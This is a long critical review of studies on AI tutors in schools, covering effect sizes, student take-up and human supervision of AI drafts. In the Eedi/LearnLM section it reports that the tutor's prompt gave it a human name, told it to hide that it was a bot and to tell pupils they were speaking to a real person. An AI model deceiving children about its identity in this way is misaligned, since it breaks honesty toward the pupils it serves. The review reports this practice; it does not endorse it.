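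The results by prior experience give some evidence that personalisation helped. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. In the pilot, harder problems seemed to help only experienced students, so difficulty alone should not have produced the beginners' gain. This evidence is weak, however, because the pilot was tiny and the difference between beginners and experienced students in the main trial could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

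Personalised sequences also made students work longer. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with personalised sequences spent about three minutes more per problem. According to The Hechinger Report, they practised for about an hour per module, compared with half an hour or less in the other group. Over ten modules, that is at least five extra hours. The researchers say the gains required no extra instruction time. This is true of the lectures, but the students spent more time on homework.

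The effect almost disappeared when Chung and colleagues adjusted for time spent. They interpret this as a sign that well-chosen problems kept students engaged. But students were not randomly assigned to spend more time, and hard problems take longer whether or not they suit the student.

Earlier research doesn't settle the question. In the researchers' list of 31 comparisons, about half found a significant benefit from adaptive teaching software, but many of those used a weak baseline, such as problems in random order, or also gave teachers extra training. Three trials compared test scores between adaptive sequences and an easy-to-hard order, and none found a significant difference. Each had between 73 and 212 students, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.15 SD.

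The conversations with the chatbot may also have contributed little to the choice of problems. In a simulation, the algorithm scored 0.942 out of 1 when its starting estimate used information from students' chats and code edits, and 0.935 when it didn't. The researchers also randomly gave students one of three versions of the chatbot, whose explanations emphasised discovery, emphasised repeated practice with feedback, or took the manner of a fellow learner. They found no detectable difference in exam results. This gives no reason to expect much from changing the style alone, though the experiment didn't test explanations matched to each student.

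### Is 0.15 SD nine months of schooling?

Chung and colleagues describe their result as equivalent to six to nine months of schooling "by some estimates", a surprising figure for reordering homework problems in a five-month course.

The researchers take a year of schooling in school systems that perform well to be worth 0.20 to 0.30 SD, so 0.15 SD equals half to three quarters of a year. The same World Bank framework has a lower benchmark of 0.15 to 0.21 SD a year, which would have given a larger estimate of about nine to twelve months. *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces that lower benchmark to literacy gains in low- and middle-income countries.

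But the benchmark is based on broad skills such as literacy, which improve slowly over a year of general schooling. The Taipei exam covered a narrow subject that many of the students had just started learning. Scores on such an exam can rise quickly, as they did in Bloom's three-week experiments, so 0.15 SD may represent much less than six months of work. A fair conversion would divide the gain by how much students normally improve in a month of the same Python course. Measuring that would require a comparable exam at the start, and the researchers don't report one. The gain of 3.6 marks is easier to interpret than the conversion, which Chung told The Hechinger Report was "not a perfect estimate".

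### A rule for moving on

The Taipei algorithm changed the difficulty of the problems, but students still had to complete a set number. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that varied the number by student. This is the experiment FutureEd described, in which students were tested a week later. Almost 7,000 students in grades 6 to 8 took part during one mathematics class in March 2026, in the same Tennessee district where Oreopoulos and Low had found that the main obstacle for Khanmigo was getting students to use it.

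All the pupils used a practice program called NUMI, which had videos, exercises, immediate marking and worked solutions. Half of them, chosen at random, also had an AI tutor. When a pupil made a mistake, the tutor went through the solution with them and asked a question at each step. Pupils without the tutor saw the worked solution, which they could skim.

Separately, the program randomly chose half the pupils to follow a mastery rule. They had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could leave an exercise, while the others could move on when they liked after a few questions. This rule is simpler than knowledge tracing because it uses only the current streak.

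Each pupil's test a week later had two questions on the topic they had practised and two on a topic only other pupils had practised. The table is calculated from the published estimates. The first three columns of figures refer to the first exercise, and the last two to the later test.

| Group | Questions completed | Minutes | Reached three in a row | Practised questions correct, out of 2 | Lead over unpractised questions |
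|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor mastery rule | 5.2 | 9.0 | 30% | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| AI only | 4.2 | 10.6 | 28% | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Mastery rule only | 9.8 | 15.7 | 58% | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| AI and mastery rule | 6.9 | 16.9 | 57% | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The mastery rule nearly doubled the amount of practice and the share of pupils who got three correct answers in a row, but without AI it did not improve their results a week later. One reason may be that three in a row is weak evidence of mastery. Pupils with the rule but no AI completed about ten questions, and a pupil with an even chance of getting each question right would have about a 51 percent chance of getting three in a row somewhere in those ten. Some pupils may also have understood the method that day and forgotten it by the following week.

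The AI tutor did help pupils recover from mistakes. Among those with the mastery rule, the next answer after a mistake was right 40 percent of the time with AI and 32 percent without it. Pupils with AI needed an average of 2.2 further attempts to reach a right answer, compared with 3.2 for pupils without it, but they took 8.2 minutes instead of 5.3. These figures are less reliable than the test results because AI also changed which pupils made mistakes. Some of the benefit came from a button that gave a hint before the pupil's first attempt, not from help after a mistake.

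Oreopoulos and colleagues consider the test question on the first exercise the clearest sign of lasting learning. Among pupils under the mastery rule, 40.2 percent of those with AI answered it correctly, compared with 37.0 percent of those without. The two groups did almost equally well on the matching question about the unpractised topic. The gain of about three points is modest and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065), but it is close to the 4.3 points that pupils with neither AI nor the rule gained from practising that exercise.

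The results in the table are less encouraging. Pupils with both AI and the mastery rule did best, but they beat pupils with neither by only 0.004 of a question. AI helped significantly more with the mastery rule than without it when the researchers counted only practised questions. That result depends partly on the slightly lower scores of pupils who had only one of the two, and it was no longer significant once the researchers subtracted scores on unpractised questions. The experiment supports combining an AI tutor with a mastery rule over using either alone, but gives little evidence that the combination is better than ordinary practice software.

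However, only 56 percent of pupils who had to follow the rule reached the second exercise, compared with 78 percent of the others. A class has a fixed length, so a program that lets slower pupils spend longer on one topic leaves them less time for the next. Somebody has to decide whether the extra time is worthwhile, and in a school the person who knows what the next lesson will require is usually the teacher.

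### How much is adaptation and how much is practice?

Extra practice explains much of the Taipei gain, and perhaps all of it, but the NUMI results show that more practice isn't always enough. The mastery rule lengthened the first exercise by nearly seven minutes, or about three quarters, but pupils without AI remembered no more as a result. The Taipei students had months to benefit from their extra hours and spent them on harder problems, whereas NUMI pupils without AI spent much of their extra time on repeated attempts at similar questions.

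There is less evidence for the kind of adaptation that chatbots do best. The guided explanations in NUMI helped pupils with their next answer but had little effect a week later, and the assistant in the Turkish experiment, which also gave hints, did not change exam marks. Bloom's mastery-learning classes made large gains without individual tutors, which suggests that pupils can learn a lot without this kind of adaptation.

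So far, the promise of a personal AI tutor seems to lie more in getting students to practise longer on suitable problems than in explaining things differently to each of them. A direct test would hold practice time constant and vary only how well the problems or explanations fit the student, which neither of these trials did.

If the benefit comes mainly through extra practice, it depends on students being willing to practise. The Taipei students had volunteered for an optional course, and passing it earned them a certificate they could use in college applications.

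## Do students use an AI tutor when it is offered to them?

Unlike the Taipei students, most pupils whom a school sends to a tutor have not signed up for extra work, and many dislike the subject they are behind in. Oreopoulos and Low followed such students for two school years in a trial in Tennessee. The students had free access to Khanmigo in mandatory sessions, but most seldom used it.

### Two years of remedial sessions

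The 18 middle schools are in Hamilton County, the district that includes Chattanooga. Students in grades 6 to 8 who are below grade level in mathematics attend a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of roughly four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo in a chat window. The other grades continued their usual sessions. Assigning whole grades meant that few teachers had to run both kinds of session.

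Khan Academy matched exercises to each student's score on MAP, the mathematics test that the district gives three times a year. Khanmigo replied to questions about the current problem with hints and further questions, not answers. Students could open it by clicking an icon or a button marked "Tutor Me". In the comparison grades, teachers used worksheets, small-group teaching and practice programs such as Waggle and IXL. Four schools used no software in those sessions, four used only software, and ten combined software with other methods.

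Students in the chosen grades practised on Khan Academy for an average of 30 minutes a week. Those still attending the sessions in the second year practised for 45 minutes. The timetable allowed for more than two hours, but assemblies, tests and staff absences used up much of it. Khan Academy recommends about half an hour a week, and few students do that much when practice is voluntary.

### What the students gained

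Being in a Khan Academy grade raised MAP scores by 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and by 0.08 SD in the second, which is statistically significant. The estimate for both years together is 0.06 SD per year. The difference between the two years could be chance, so the trial doesn't prove that the program worked better once schools were used to it.

These intention-to-treat effects include many students who were no longer in the sessions. Students left once their scores had improved enough, and 40 percent of the sample had left by the final term. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the comparison because dropping them would have removed the students the program had helped most. The researchers estimated the effect of attending for a full year at 0.14 SD by dividing the second-year effect by about 0.6, the share of the time that students had spent in the sessions. This calculation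 assumes that the program had no effect on students after they left, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some benefit.

That is about half the average effect of human tutoring programmes, for a licence that costs about $15 per student per year. The $15 excludes the staff who ran the sessions, whom the district was already paying, so a school without such sessions would have to pay for staff as well. Oreopoulos and Low warn against treating the comparison as an argument for replacing tutors or teachers, since human tutoring still produces more learning per student. They have yet to add the results of Tennessee's state examination, which will be a useful check because MAP scores also determined which exercises Khan Academy set, and students may have practised what MAP tests.

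### Why practice gets the credit

No group in the Tennessee trial used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial cannot measure what the tutor added. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in reporting that the tutor "didn't add anything", although indirect evidence suggests that any benefit came from practice rather than from the tutor.

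An earlier study by Taryn Eames and colleagues estimated that students gain an average of 0.0047 SD from each hour on Khan Academy without an AI tutor, and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where students mastered skills efficiently. In the second year in Tennessee, students in the chosen grades practised for an average of 10.8 hours before the final test. At the earlier rates, that much practice would raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The measured effect was 0.08 SD, so practice alone could account for it. The tutor may still have contributed a little, because Eames and colleagues found that weaker students gained less per hour, and the Tennessee students were all weak. Oreopoulos and Low think these students gained so much per hour because they were supervised in a regular session.

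They also compared students within the Khan Academy grades. Each additional skill mastered per week was associated with a test score 0.015 SD higher, and each additional weekly conversation with Khanmigo was associated with a score 0.006 SD higher. The association with conversations disappeared when they compared students who had mastered the same number of skills. If talking to Khanmigo helped students master skills, though, that comparison would hide the benefit. Even before the adjustment, the association was weak, and keener students may have both talked more and learned more.

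An AI tutor can't do much for students who don't use it. For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages to Khanmigo with records of the students' roughly 100,000 exercise sessions. Of these students, 96 percent wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent no message on two thirds of the days they practised and wrote to it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake.

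### What students typed

The next table shows what the messages contained. The examples are the researchers' paraphrases, which they altered slightly to protect the students' identities.

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer to a question from Khanmigo | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer." |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
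| Little effort, or a request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Nothing to do with the exercise | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

The 14.5 percent figure probably understates how often students were thinking. The student who typed "6 x 8" was answering a question about how she got 48, and that is a fair explanation of her step. A tutor that teaches by asking questions will get many short answers. Conversations were rare, but when students wrote after a mistake, they typically sent three messages, and some sent many more.

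Some mistakes are slips that students can correct without a tutor. A teacher was also in the room with a small group, and Khanmigo's records would not show when a student asked her for help. So the 17 percent figure doesn't show that students refused help they needed five times out of six, but the AI tutor still did little of the tutoring.

### Why students avoid asking for help

When the pupil from the earlier example turns 3(x − 2) = 12 into 3x − 2 = 12, the program marks her answer wrong. She can guess again in a few seconds. To get help from a tutor, she first has to suspect that she has misunderstood a rule rather than made a slip, decide that it's worth a few minutes to find out, and put into words a confusion she can't yet locate. Then she has to answer the tutor's questions.

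Pupils have to make the effort now, and the reward, if any, is a better mark some weeks later. Economists use the term "present bias" for the tendency to give too much weight to immediate burdens like this effort. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that present bias, habit and struggling students' general reluctance to seek help together explain much of what they saw. Asking for the answer is a reasonable way to finish an exercise, and one student told Khanmigo to hand it over because the question was already marked wrong and there was no point in doing it again.

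Embarrassment also keeps students quiet in class, and a private chatbot should remove it. Most students still didn't ask questions, which suggests that embarrassment was not the main obstacle, at least for this group.

Barshay offers a more pointed explanation, that students tried to get answers out of Khanmigo and largely gave up when it refused. The paraphrased messages include several such attempts. But students who were still in the remedial sessions had about 2.6 conversations a week in autumn 2025 and about the same number the next spring, so they did not abandon it over that period, though some may have done so earlier. If the refusals put them off, a tutor that gave answers would have been more popular, but the Turkish experiment suggests that students might have learned less from it.

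Software can also make it needlessly hard for students to get help. *The 5 Percent Problem*, a 2024 article by Laurence Holt in Education Next, describes a classroom where students could watch a video explaining something they found hard. Few did, because the program counted it as a hint and deducted points, which could send them back to the start of the problem set. In another class, a program told a seventh grader to isolate a variable "using the principles of equivalency and inverse operations". She clicked each answer in turn. She didn't understand the question, and the program gave her no way to look up "isolate".

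### Khan Academy's response

Sal Khan said much the same about Khanmigo four months before the trial's results appeared. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told Chalkbeat in April 2026, in an interview the Miami Herald also published as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared the tutor to a person who sits at the back of a class and waits for students to ask for help, which he said some will do but most won't.

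Critics took this as an admission of defeat. Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, declared that the idea of software that tutors as well as a human was dead. Khan, in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, objected that he had been talking about the first version, which had worked as intended for students who engaged with it. To support the claim that it worked, he described how the tutor behaved but gave no results from a test.

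In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan reads the trial more favourably than the researchers do. He emphasises the 0.14 SD result and rightly points out that most of the comparison grades were using rival software, so the figure measures an advantage over those products and not over doing nothing. But he also describes it as the result for students who stayed in the sessions all year, and argues that it would have been higher if the students who improved most hadn't left. This is a misreading, because the calculation already includes the gains of the students who left and attributes them to the time students spent in the sessions. Khan accepts that students made little use of Khanmigo, which he blames on barriers to asking for help and an interface that offered help only when students asked.

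Khan Academy had decided to rebuild the product in January 2025. According to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*, about 5,100 students in five districts tried the new version in 2025–26, and the company planned to give it to all its partner districts in summer 2026. Khanmigo is now part of the exercise page. Barshay reports that a student who asks for help before trying a problem gets little more than a hint and some encouragement, but that after a wrong answer the tutor appears unprompted and offers to work through the problem. It also receives information about which earlier skills the student has mastered, so it can suggest going back to them. Schools can turn it off.

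The Tennessee trial ended before the full redesign arrived, but it included a small test of part of the idea. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed the old version so that the tutor opened automatically shortly after the page loaded. This saved students a click, but they still had to think of something to say. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to the tutor, either in general or after a mistake.

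The redesign goes further, because the tutor starts a conversation when a student makes a mistake, which gives them something specific to discuss. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* says that some of the changes are working well and others still need improvement, but gives no test results. Khan also told Barshay that he plans to count problems redone with Khanmigo's help towards the correct answers a student needs. This would give students a reason to use the tutor, but it would also make their correct answers a poorer guide to what they can do alone, unless the program gives less weight to the assisted ones.

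### The five percent problem

Low use was a problem for school software long before chatbots. In 2022, researchers at Khan Academy reported a gain of 0.26 SD among students who used the site as recommended, for at least 30 minutes a week. Holt found that 4.7 percent of the students in the study used it that much. Other companies have published similar gains for the small groups of students who used their products as recommended, and Holt named this pattern the five percent problem.

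If the whole 0.26 SD is a real effect for 4.7% of students and everyone else gains nothing, the average gain is 0.26 × 0.047, or about 0.01 SD, which is too small for a school to notice in its results. The 0.26 SD may not be a real effect, because students who choose to do half an hour of mathematics a week are likely to be the motivated ones. Holt suggests that they might have done as well with pencil and paper.

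By this standard, Tennessee's schools did well. They put Khan Academy on the timetable, with a teacher in the room, and the average student reached half an hour a week. This largely solved the problem of getting students to practice. Getting them to use the AI tutor in the same sessions was still a problem, because they had to do the exercises but could choose whether to discuss them with the tutor.

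### Helpers for young readers

A person might be able to get children to use an AI tutor even if software can't. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Access is Not Enough*, using a reading program for elementary-school pupils in two American districts. The program did all the teaching. One group of children worked on it alone, and the other had a human helper who encouraged them, kept order and fixed technical problems.

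In the first district, the helpers were staff at five after-school centres. They helped 84 children in grades 1 to 5, while 90 worked alone. In the second, the sessions took place during school, and the helpers were middle-school students who were good at English and had a free period. They helped 36 children in grades 1 to 3, while 145 worked alone. Each helper took a group of two to five. In a half-hour session, the group spent ten minutes on a check-in, about fifteen on the program and the last few on reflection. Children without a helper were supposed to use the program for the whole half-hour, at least twice a week.

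Children working alone used the program for an average of 2.2 minutes a week in the first district and 5.2 in the second. Four in ten of them in the first district and nearly half in the second never used it. Having a helper added about one minute a week in the first district, an increase that could be due to chance, and 4.4 minutes in the second. The number of stories children read rose by 71 percent in the first district and 80 percent in the second, but from a very low base. In the first district, it rose from roughly one story every three and a half weeks to one every two weeks.

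Reading scores did not improve. The estimates were slightly negative in both districts and too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss. A gain would have been surprising, since the helpers added about 22 minutes of reading practice per child over the whole study in one district and 98 in the other. The program's supplier says that children usually begin to benefit at 30 minutes a week.

On average, the children used the program in only four or five weeks of a study that lasted between 14 and 31 weeks, and in those weeks they averaged 13 and 26 minutes. It seems more likely that sessions often didn't happen, or that the adults in charge used the time for something else, than that bored children logged in and gave up. The researchers counted minutes on the program but did not report what happened in the room, so they can't distinguish these explanations. Helpers made no difference to whether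 a child ever used the program, and their effect varied a good deal from site to site, which also suggests that much depended on how each school was organised.

Among the children working alone, stronger readers were more likely to use the program, and those receiving special education were less likely to. Schools may have deliberately excused some of the children in special education. Apart from those cases, a program bought to help weak readers catch up was used mainly by stronger readers.

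Susanna Loeb, one of the researchers and the director of Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator, told LA School Report (*AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*) that the "biggest finding" about AI tutors so far "is that the take-up is very low". The company behind Amira, an AI reading tutor that several states have paid for, replied that research shows such tutors work when schools implement them well, which is compatible with low take-up. A mother in New Mexico told the same publication that her daughter had used Amira at home, while her son looked at the screen and wouldn't start.

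### Teachers who set the problems

A mathematics program called Goblins seems to have done better at getting pupils to take part. About 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Teachers chose or uploaded the problems and decided which pupils should do them. Pupils worked on a virtual whiteboard and could talk to the AI tutor aloud in English, Spanish or six other languages. The tutor could answer through a cartoon version of their teacher.

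Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that half the pupils solved at least two problems a week on Goblins, or more than 50 over the year. These pupils scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who had used Goblins less or not at all. Accelerate, the non-profit that commissioned the evaluation from Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, equates this to three extra months of learning.

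The study doesn't show that Goblins caused the difference, because nobody randomly assigned pupils to solve 50 problems. Suppose two pupils had the same score the previous spring, but one attends every day and finishes her work while the other often misses school and leaves work undone. The first will solve more Goblins problems, but she would probably have learned more mathematics even without them. Researchers can match pupils on earlier scores and background, but those records don't show how hard each pupil will work this year. Some teachers gave Goblins mainly to struggling pupils, which could also distort the comparison, perhaps in the other direction. Accelerate hopes to pay for a randomised trial.

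Even if the whole 0.11 SD gain were real, it would apply to only half the pupils. If the other half gained nothing, the average gain across the district would be about 0.055 SD, close to the effect of offering Khan Academy in Tennessee.

Two problems a week is also a low threshold. Only 6 percent of the pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week, the threshold in Khan Academy's 2022 study. The company makes a much more flattering comparison in Altman's *What Makes Goblins So Engaging?*, which sets Khan Academy's 4.7 percent beside 55 percent for Goblins. Altman gives the 55 percent as the share of Goblins pupils whose scores grew by at least 0.26 SD, but the 4.7 percent is the share of Khan Academy pupils who met the half-hour threshold. Many pupils improve by 0.26 SD in a year without any particular program. On the half-hour measure, which Holt used, the two products are about level, at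 6 percent for Goblins and 4.7 percent for Khan Academy.

Still, half of a large group did some work on Goblins regularly, including many English learners and pupils with disabilities. Liu suspects that pupils wanted to use it because they could hear and answer a version of their own teacher. A simpler explanation is that their real teacher had assigned the work. The study can't separate the two explanations because pupils got the voice, the whiteboard and the assignments together. In *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), Accelerate promises to publish a summary of every study in the series that includes the Goblins study, whatever the findings, so disappointing results for other products should become public.

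### Better models, more active software or a person?

Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is "ready to go" for keen students who want a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way. If he is right, a model that explains mathematics better will do little for most students. The median student in Tennessee wrote nothing in 83 percent of the sessions where they made a mistake, so the quality of the explanations made no difference in those sessions.

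Other improvements might help more because they make it easier to ask for help. Pupils don't have to describe their working to a tutor that can see it, or type to one they can talk to. Altman argues that a confused pupil often doesn't know what to ask, so the tutor has to read her work and offer help without being asked. This fits the evidence on help avoidance, but evidence about Goblins supports it less, because nobody has yet tested whether pupils use the same tutor more when it has these abilities.

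More active software has some experimental support. In the NUMI experiment, which Oreopoulos and colleagues ran in the same Tennessee district, the tutor stepped in after a mistake without being asked. The mastery rule gave pupils a reason to pay attention to the guidance, because they would soon have to answer another question without help. But the benefit a week later was small and uncertain. The experiment also covered only one lesson, and pupils who put up with an uninvited tutor for that long may stop making an effort with it after a few months.

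Having an adult present was not enough to get students to use an AI tutor either. In Tennessee, having a teacher in the room for two years got students to practise but not to talk to Khanmigo. The helpers in the reading trials were told to encourage children but had little success. A teacher has the authority to decide that the class will do an exercise and discuss it, which a helper mostly lacks. Pupils in Sierra Leone used an AI tutor heavily in lessons that their teachers led, whereas students at the University of Maryland, who could choose whether to use theirs, used it little.

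Human tutoring also has a take-up problem. About half the students offered Saga's tutoring in the first Chicago trial never started, mostly for practical reasons. But those who came sat opposite a tutor who could see when they had stopped working and would say something. If an AI tutor needs an adult for every two to five students to achieve the same effect, it loses most of its price advantage, and a school could train that adult to do the tutoring instead.

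## Does a person need to check what an AI tutor says?

Some companies pay adults to check the AI tutor instead of encouraging the students. In supervised tutoring, a person reads each message the AI drafts and can change it before the student sees it. The argument for this has four premises:

1. AI tutors make mistakes.
2. Pupils are badly placed to notice them, because they are still learning the subject.
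3. Some replies may be unsafe for a child or stray from the curriculum.
4. A person can catch these replies at a cost that schools can bear.

Even if all four are true, a person might not need to check every message, because a cheaper safeguard could work nearly as well.

### A trial in five British schools

The main evidence comes from a trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*. Google ran the trial with Eedi, a British mathematics platform, in May and June 2025. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi for an hour a week in mathematics lessons. Eedi sets multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option matches a known misconception. If the question were to solve 3(x − 2) = 12, for instance, choosing 14/3 would suggest the bracket mistake from the earlier examples.

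When pupils got the first question on a topic wrong, 91 of them received a prewritten hint about their misconception, and the other 74 started a typed conversation with a tutor. For each conversation, the platform randomly assigned either a human tutor to write the messages or Google's LearnLM to draft them for a human tutor to check, so the kind of tutor could change from one mistake to the next. LearnLM's prompt contained the question, the pupil's answer, an explanation of the misconception, and instructions to ask short questions and not give the answer.

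The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers who both taught pupils directly and supervised LearnLM. As supervisors, they could approve, edit or replace its drafts, and they had to keep revising until they would have been happy to send the message as their own.

Before the trial, the researchers told pupils that their tutors might use AI, but nothing on the screen during a conversation showed whether LearnLM was involved. LearnLM's prompt included a human name for it to use, an instruction not to let pupils know it was a bot, and a suggestion to remind rude pupils that "you are speaking to a real person". That claim was partly true, because a teacher approved every message. Google's LearnLM team has suggested that students put in less effort when they think they are working with an AI, so a tutor that openly identified itself as AI might have done less well.

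### What the supervisors changed

The tutors sent 74.4 percent of the 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted unchanged, and another 2.0 percent with only one or two characters altered, usually to delete an emoji. When they made a change, the median edit was 59 characters, or about ten words.

Supervision matters more than these figures suggest, because a typical conversation had about eight drafts and tutors changed about two of them. If the changes had been spread at random, only one conversation in eleven would have reached the pupil exactly as LearnLM wrote it. The true share is probably higher, because some conversations needed more correction than others. Later drafts also followed messages that tutors had already improved, so LearnLM might have done worse alone.

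The most common reason for a change, in 44.3 percent of cases, was the pace of the conversation. LearnLM often kept asking questions after the pupil had found the answer and wanted to leave. Another 33.6 percent of changes made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5 percent adjusted its tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

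Some of these faults came from the prompt. It specified "a creative variety of emojis", which the human tutors deleted one at a time. It also allowed LearnLM to keep questioning a pupil who already had the right answer. A developer could fix both problems by rewriting the prompt, which would be much less work than having teachers correct them in every conversation.

### Would a pupil notice a mistake?

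After the trial, tutors reviewed the messages they had edited or rewritten and found five factual errors, or 0.1 percent of all drafts. The true number may be higher, because the review did not cover messages the tutors had approved, and they may have missed errors in those.

LearnLM's prompt also explained the correct answer, which made its task easier. On Google's test with Khan Academy data, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a later model, misjudged one in five wrong answers. Accuracy is only part of good tutoring. *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, a study published by Cambridge University Press & Assessment on 1 December 2026, found that teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), the AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback.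 The first premise is therefore true, but in school mathematics a supervisor may do more good by improving the teaching than by catching factual errors.

There is little direct evidence on whether pupils notice a tutor's errors. The five errors in the trial suggest that some are easier to notice than others. The tutor twice misstated the answer the pupil had just given, once included the word for "triangle" in Chinese characters, and once asked for three numbers when there were two. A pupil would probably have noticed most of these. In the fifth error, the tutor gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3, which a pupil who was unsure about factors might have accepted.

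Errors are hardest to notice when they match what the pupil already believes. If a tutor told the pupil from the earlier examples that 3x − 2 = 12 was a correct first line, she would have no reason to object. The second premise is most plausible for such errors, which may also be among the most damaging.

### How safe is zero in 3,617?

The reviewers found no harmful messages. This is reassuring, but a trial this size can't rule out rare harmful messages. When something hasn't happened in *n* independent attempts, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate at about 3 ÷ *n*. Here that is 3 ÷ 3,617, or roughly one message in 1,200. At that rate, a service that sent a million messages would send more than 800 harmful ones.

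The true rate for a mathematics tutor is probably far lower. Eedi's conversations were short, covered a single question each and took place during lessons. A chatbot that will discuss anything with a child at home late at night carries more risk, but this trial doesn't indicate how much more.

Sometimes the pupil's message matters more than the tutor's reply. For example, a child might mention being hurt at home while asking about fractions. A teacher vetting the conversation would see this at once and know what to do. An unsupervised tutor needs some way to alert an adult.

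### Did the pupils learn more?

The table gives the percentage of pupils' attempts that succeeded after each kind of help, adjusted for how well the pupils had done before the trial.

| Outcome | Hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Any later question on the topic | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

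The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils were answering a new question without help. After a conversation with supervised LearnLM, they did 5.5 percentage points better than after one with a human tutor (95 percent interval −1.4 to 12.4). The researchers put the probability that supervised LearnLM was better at 93.6 percent.

The real uncertainty is probably greater. The comparison uses 704 answers from at most 74 pupils, and the researchers describe adjusting for pupils' earlier performance but not for any other similarity between answers from the same pupil. It also includes only pupils who started the next topic on the same day, which happened after 75 percent of conversations with a human tutor and 70 percent of those with LearnLM. If LearnLM's conversations took longer, slower pupils may have run out of time, leaving quicker ones in the comparison.

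When the results came out, Eedi announced that AI tutoring with a human in the loop outperforms human-only support. In *Launched*, which introduces the follow-up trial, Eedi calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions". That is a better description, since the results come from five schools over seven weeks.

### The missing comparison

The trial tested LearnLM and a qualified teacher working together. LearnLM never wrote to pupils directly, so the trial can't show how well it would have taught them unsupervised. A reader who commented on Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children* pointed out that these pupils in effect had two tutors. FutureEd's *Research Notes* goes too far when it says the results suggest that the AI can work reliably "on its own". A high approval rate is a good reason to try unsupervised tutoring, but it doesn't measure how much pupils would learn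 from it.

Supervision may have reduced the benefit. In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Bibi Groot, a behavioural scientist at Eedi, suggests that LearnLM did better than the human tutors because it made pupils think about where they had gone wrong, whereas the tutors tended to find the misconception and fix it quickly. If she is right, supervisors who cut LearnLM's questions short may have made it less effective. But they may also have stopped frustrated pupils from giving up. To find out, researchers would need a group of pupils who received LearnLM's messages unedited.

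Education Week (2026) notes that little research exists on AI tutoring without human oversight. The AI tutors in StudentBench did well without oversight, but their students were adults, who would have recognised a strange reply more easily than a 13-year-old.

### The follow-up trial

Eedi and Google began a larger trial in spring 2026, with 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools. Each pupil stays in one of four groups for the whole trial. One group gets videos and practice questions, and another gets a human tutor. The third gets an AI tutor with access to the question and the likely misconception, and the fourth gets one that also has access to the pupil's history. The main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company, which will be a stronger measure than whether pupils answer the next question on Eedi correctly.

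Brazão (2026) registered the plan in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* when the researchers expected 1,200 pupils. That number would have given them a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups, and a 99 percent chance of detecting 0.2 SD. The larger sample will help, but a school term may be too short. An earlier trial of the whole Eedi platform found no clear gain after six months and an effect of 0.17 after twelve.

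Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any by early December. The results won't settle whether supervision is necessary, because human tutors again vet every AI message.

*Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) describes another trial, running in 28 UK schools in 2026–27, in which an AI tutor opens a conversation after a wrong answer and a human tutor joins when the pupil asks for help. Only some year groups in each school have the platform, so the trial will show whether the platform as a whole works, but not what the human tutor adds. The human tutor's involvement also depends on pupils asking for help, which many in Tennessee rarely did.

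### When the AI advises the tutor

Researchers at Stanford University tested AI as an assistant to human tutors. Their program, Tutor CoPilot, shows the tutor three possible replies to a pupil's message. The tutor can choose one, edit it, ask for new ones or ignore them. According to FutureEd, between March and May 2024 the researchers randomly assigned 1,000 elementary-school pupils to typed sessions with a tutor who had Tutor CoPilot or one who didn't.

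Pupils whose tutors had the program were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was up to nine points among pupils of lower-rated and less experienced tutors. Tutors with the program more often asked pupils to explain their thinking, while those without it relied more on general encouragement. The program cost about $20 per tutor, which is small compared with a tutor's wages.

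The pupils who gained most had tutors who were probably the least able to recognise a bad suggestion from the AI. If the AI had often made serious errors, these tutors would probably have passed on more of them, and their pupils would have gained less. This suggests that the advice was, on average, good enough to help even without an expert checking it. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* that such support can be particularly effective for less experienced tutors. However, topic mastery during the programme is a short-term measure, and FutureEd reports no test from later in the year.

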